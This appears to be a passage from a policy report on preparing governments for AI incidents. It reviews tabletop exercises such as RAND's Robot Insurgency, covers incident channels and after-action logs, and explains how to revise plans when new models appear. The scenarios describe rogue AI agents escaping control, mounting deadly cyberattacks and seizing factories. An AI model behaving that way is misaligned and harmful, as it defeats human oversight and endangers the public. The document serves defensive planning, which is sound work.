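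An incident channel would require more from the United States and China. An American official who explains how a model escaped may also reveal a weakness that China could use, and a Chinese official would have the same worry. The two governments could therefore start by sharing only when the incident began, which networks it has reached, and whom to call. Chatham House suggests that middle-sized powers such as Singapore, Switzerland and the UK could provide neutral venues for such talks.

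A phone line between governments is of no use if one side refuses to answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A channel between technical agencies might survive such disputes better than one between ministers, especially if the staff already spoke regularly about small incidents. During the Cold War, operators in Washington and Moscow sent each other test messages every hour.

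## How plans are tested and kept current

A test message shows only that a phone line works. To find out whether the officials at each end would know what to say in a crisis, governments can hold a tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through an invented crisis in their own or assigned roles.

Suppose the facilitator of an exercise announces that it is nine o'clock on a Saturday night and two hospitals have reported the same intrusion. A health ministry official says she would ask the developer to switch off the model, but nobody has the developer's phone number. The facilitator then asks which law would let the ministry order hospitals to disconnect, and two lawyers name different ones. Sixteen people find these gaps in about two hours of meeting. If they found them during an attack, several more hospitals could lose their records in that time.

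A tabletop exercise is less useful for checking whether people and equipment can do what the plan assumes. An official can say "we isolate the servers" without anyone learning whether the engineers know how. Ian West and Keith Gologorsky argue in *Train as you fight* (2026) that agencies need realistic, military-style exercises as well as checklists and response plans. For an AI plan, that could mean putting a harmless program on a server company's machines and timing how long its engineers take to find it. Such a drill costs more than a tabletop and tests fewer decisions, so it makes sense to hold the tabletop first.

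### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, uncontrolled AI agents turn out to be behind a huge cyberattack. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Smith and colleagues describe a two-hour session for ten to sixteen people who need no preparation. The facilitator played the national security adviser, and the participants played the president's other senior advisers. After an expert briefed them on the crisis, they discussed possible responses and recommended one to the president.

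In the first turn, the attack had hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks. By the second turn, the agents had spread through systems worldwide and begun taking control of factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

Players favoured different responses depending on who was behind the attack, and these responses conflicted most clearly over how to treat China. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. Against terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. Against a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks, which the United States could hardly ask for while mobilising against China.

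Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that attackers might have compromised. This is probably the most useful result for someone drafting a playbook, because officials can take these steps first and leave the others until they know more.

In all four runs, players wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it selectively. They didn't know which infrastructure to unplug first, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised ordinary communications too. A government that had run the exercise only once could have missed this problem, which is a good reason to repeat an exercise with different people.

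Smith and colleagues list five playbooks that the players wanted.

| Playbook | What it would have to settle |
|---|---|
| Public messages | What to tell people, and whether civilians should destroy robots that might be dangerous |
| International cooperation | How to get help from other countries within days |
| Targeted shutdown | Which infrastructure to switch off without catastrophic effects on residents |
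| Continued AI development | How to keep building AI for cyber defence during an attack |
| Rules of engagement | How the government may act against an autonomous system |

The players disagreed about what some of these should contain. For example, some wanted public messages to ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the response.

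### RAND's other exercises

Girven, who works on RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios when the first after-action report came out in October 2025. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. The first report was *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), and a later one was *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers three sessions that RAND Europe developed with UK AISI and Mila, a Canadian AI institute.

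| Exercise | Players | Crisis | What they disagreed about or struggled to judge | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | Six groups | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach artificial general intelligence within a year; a US company then says it has got there | Whether the technical claims were true, and how much the first country would gain | Ways to check such claims and work with AI companies |
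| Robot Insurgency | Four groups, 50 people | An unexplained cyberattack turns out to be the work of AI agents | Who was responsible | Rapid analysis, resilient infrastructure and a plan |
| Viral Uplift | Ten groups, 119 people | An AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic, while others race to acquire similar weapons | Whether to restrict AI models or pursue particular attackers | Above all, disease surveillance and early warning |
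| European sessions | Three groups of 15 to 20 senior officials, in Germany, the Netherlands and France | Criminals exploit a model that the government has funded; a downloadable rival then appears | When cyberattacks become a national crisis, and whether to act against the developer | Agreed triggers and independent testing |

In three of the four exercises, players wanted the government to be able to judge AI systems without relying on what developers say about them. Technical staff who can do this therefore look like a safer investment than something players requested in only one scenario. However, RAND helped design all four exercises, so they are not independent of one another.

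In the European sessions, officials had no agreed trigger for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. Observers saw this delay happen, which makes it stronger evidence than a request for triggers, but it doesn't show how much time a trigger would have saved.

### What exercises can't show

Seventeen of the 50 people in the Robot Insurgency runs were current or former US officials, and the other 33 were analysts. Eleven of the officials played in the fourth run, while the third had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior. RAND invited people whose offices dealt with AI or national security, then added others whom invitees and its own experts recommended. The runs may therefore have included few officials who think the danger is exaggerated.

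The choice of players can change a game's recommendations. In Two Moonshots, players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

The designers also influence what players discuss. RAND chose to emphasise loss of control because the possible harm is so large, so the choice isn't evidence of how likely it is. In the first turn, the designers withheld the attacker's identity and asked players to consider who was responsible, so it isn't surprising that attribution became a central issue. In the second turn, they gave a definite answer after a week, which real investigators might not be able to do. The exercise also covers only one version of loss of control, while Mengesha and colleagues allow for eight.

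A request for a plan also does not prove that the plan would help, and note-takers recorded some needs that players only implied. A better test would give some groups a plan and compare them with groups that had none. Four runs would be too few. Suppose two of the four groups would have done well anyway and the plan made no difference. If RAND gave plans to two groups at random, there would be a one in six chance that they were the two that did well. With ten groups, five of which would have done well anyway, the chance that five randomly assigned plans went to exactly those groups would be one in 252. RAND has held enough exercises to make such a comparison possible. Smith and colleagues suggested a step in this direction. In later runs, players would criticise ready-made playbooks or have a tool for identifying the attacker.

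Exercises are much better at finding faults in a plan than at forecasting events. For example, if nobody in the room has the AI developer's phone number, the ministry can check the next morning whether anyone else does. An exercise can reveal this kind of problem even if it has few players and its scenario is unrealistic.

### Exercises involving governments

In 2024 CISA held two tabletop exercises with AI companies, other agencies and foreign partners. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency wanted to see how companies would handle an incident involving an AI system and what information they could share. In the second exercise, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tested a draft playbook, which CISA published in January 2025. Testing a draft on the people who will use it is good practice.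 But this playbook covers voluntary cooperation, and CISA still had to wait weeks for access to Mythos in April 2026.

Financial authorities have done more to retest what they learned. On 18 May 2026, finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G7 group of large advanced economies practised responding to a cyberattack on all their countries at once. The U.S. Treasury (2026) says they tested improvements identified in earlier exercises and adopted a strategy for holding more. The Treasury doesn't mention AI in its description of the attack and gives no results, so outsiders can't tell whether the improvements worked.

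The G7 may hold an exercise on AI. In October, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the group would practise for AI-driven cyberattacks on the financial system, according to Colliander's *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (2026). The official communiqué was less specific. Ministers and central bankers had discussed how frontier models affect cyber risk and how to strengthen their collective preparedness, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7*. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reported that officials had not announced a date.

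Members of the US House of Representatives also took part in a war game in July 2026, discussing how to respond to AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a fictional crisis over Taiwan (DiMolfetta 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). Exercises with legislators could be especially useful for finding legal powers the government lacks, since the players can propose a law afterwards.

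Leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI have practised for a public and political revolt against their industry after a catastrophic event, according to an Axios story described in Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026). If companies and governments practise separately, neither will learn where their plans conflict. Egan and colleagues recommend regular tabletop exercises for companies, governments and non-profit organisations together.

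### Ownership and after-action review

One named official in the standing body should be responsible for the plan, with the authority to amend it and reconvene the other organisations. Each organisation also needs someone responsible for its own steps, because the official won't know when a server company replaces its software. The official has a reason to want exercises to go well, so another office should write the scenarios and report what went wrong.

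In an after-action review, participants compare the plan with what happened, ask why the two differed, and agree on what to change. Someone then has to make those changes, and officials let this work slip after both the Cygnus and Hurricane Pam exercises. The log below, for the invented Saturday-night exercise, lists an owner, a deadline and a test for each fault.

| Fault | Owner | Deadline | Test before closing it |
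|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can reach the developer at night | Duty manager at the planning body | Two weeks | Someone answers an unannounced call at 3 a.m. |
| The server company can't find the model | The company's head of security | Three months | Engineers find a harmless test program within an hour |
| No clear law lets the ministry disconnect hospitals | The ministry's chief lawyer | One month for advice, six for a draft bill | An outside lawyer confirms that the power exists |

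Without the last column, the server company could mark its task complete by writing a new procedure that doesn't work. Only the legislature can fix the legal fault, because it requires creating a missing power. Until then, hospitals could sign voluntary agreements to disconnect when the ministry asks, and the plan should state that the ministry can't force them.

Egan and colleagues also want a mechanism for learning from real incidents, which are valuable because no exercise designer chose what would happen. Planners can also learn from other organisations' incidents. For example, they could check when the Hugging Face break-in would have met their plan's trigger. OpenAI was slow to notice it, so a plan triggered by the developer's report would have started late. If victims' reports also counted, officials could have started when Hugging Face detected the intrusion. Planners should then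 test the revised plan on older scenarios, so that they don't prepare only for a repeat of the latest incident.

### When to revise the plan

A yearly review is too slow for the parts of a plan that depend on what AI can do. Figures from the Government Office for Science imply that the length of the software tasks the best models can complete has been doubling about every three months. At that rate, it would grow about fifteenfold between annual reviews. Other abilities may improve more slowly, but planners can't assume they will.

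The plan's owner can keep a short list of its assumptions, such as "the developer can switch off any model able to do this". Each assumption gets a signpost that would show it to be false. When a major model comes out, testers check the list, and the owner revises only the steps that depend on a failed assumption. Revising the whole plan after every release would be a mistake, because hospital staff would have to keep relearning it and some would end up with an old version.

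Fixed review dates still work well for details that become outdated whatever happens in AI. Engineers change jobs and ministries reorganise, so someone should call every phone number in the plan each month.

### A plan overtaken by a new model

Suppose a health ministry has tested the available models and found that only those running on their developers' servers can take over a hospital network without expert help. Its plan therefore begins with a call to the developer, which can block the attacker within an hour. Then a company releases a downloadable model that can also take over a hospital network without expert help. Shamir and colleagues describe a similar case in the European sessions, where a downloadable rival removed the leverage that officials had over the first developer.

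The table assumes that the attack reaches two more hospitals every hour. All the numbers are invented.

| | Before the release | After it, with the old plan | After it, with a revised plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials do | Ask the developer to block the attacker | Call the developer, which can't help, then wait for server companies to find the machines | Tell hospitals to disconnect and use paper records |
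| Time until the attack stops spreading | 1 hour | 10 hours | 3 hours |
| More hospitals hit | 2 | 20 | 6 |

The trigger, the lead agency and most of the public messages still work, so the plan's owner can change the first step on the day the model is released. But hospitals might need four months of practice before they could all disconnect within three hours, and an attacker could download the model on release day.

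The ministry therefore needs an earlier signpost. If downloadable models catch up with the best private ones after six months, the ministry could start training the hospitals when the first private model passes the test, and they would be ready two months before the downloadable version arrived. If the gap is only three months, the training would finish a month late. The ministry would then have to start when a model passes part of the test, or train the hospitals without waiting for a signpost.
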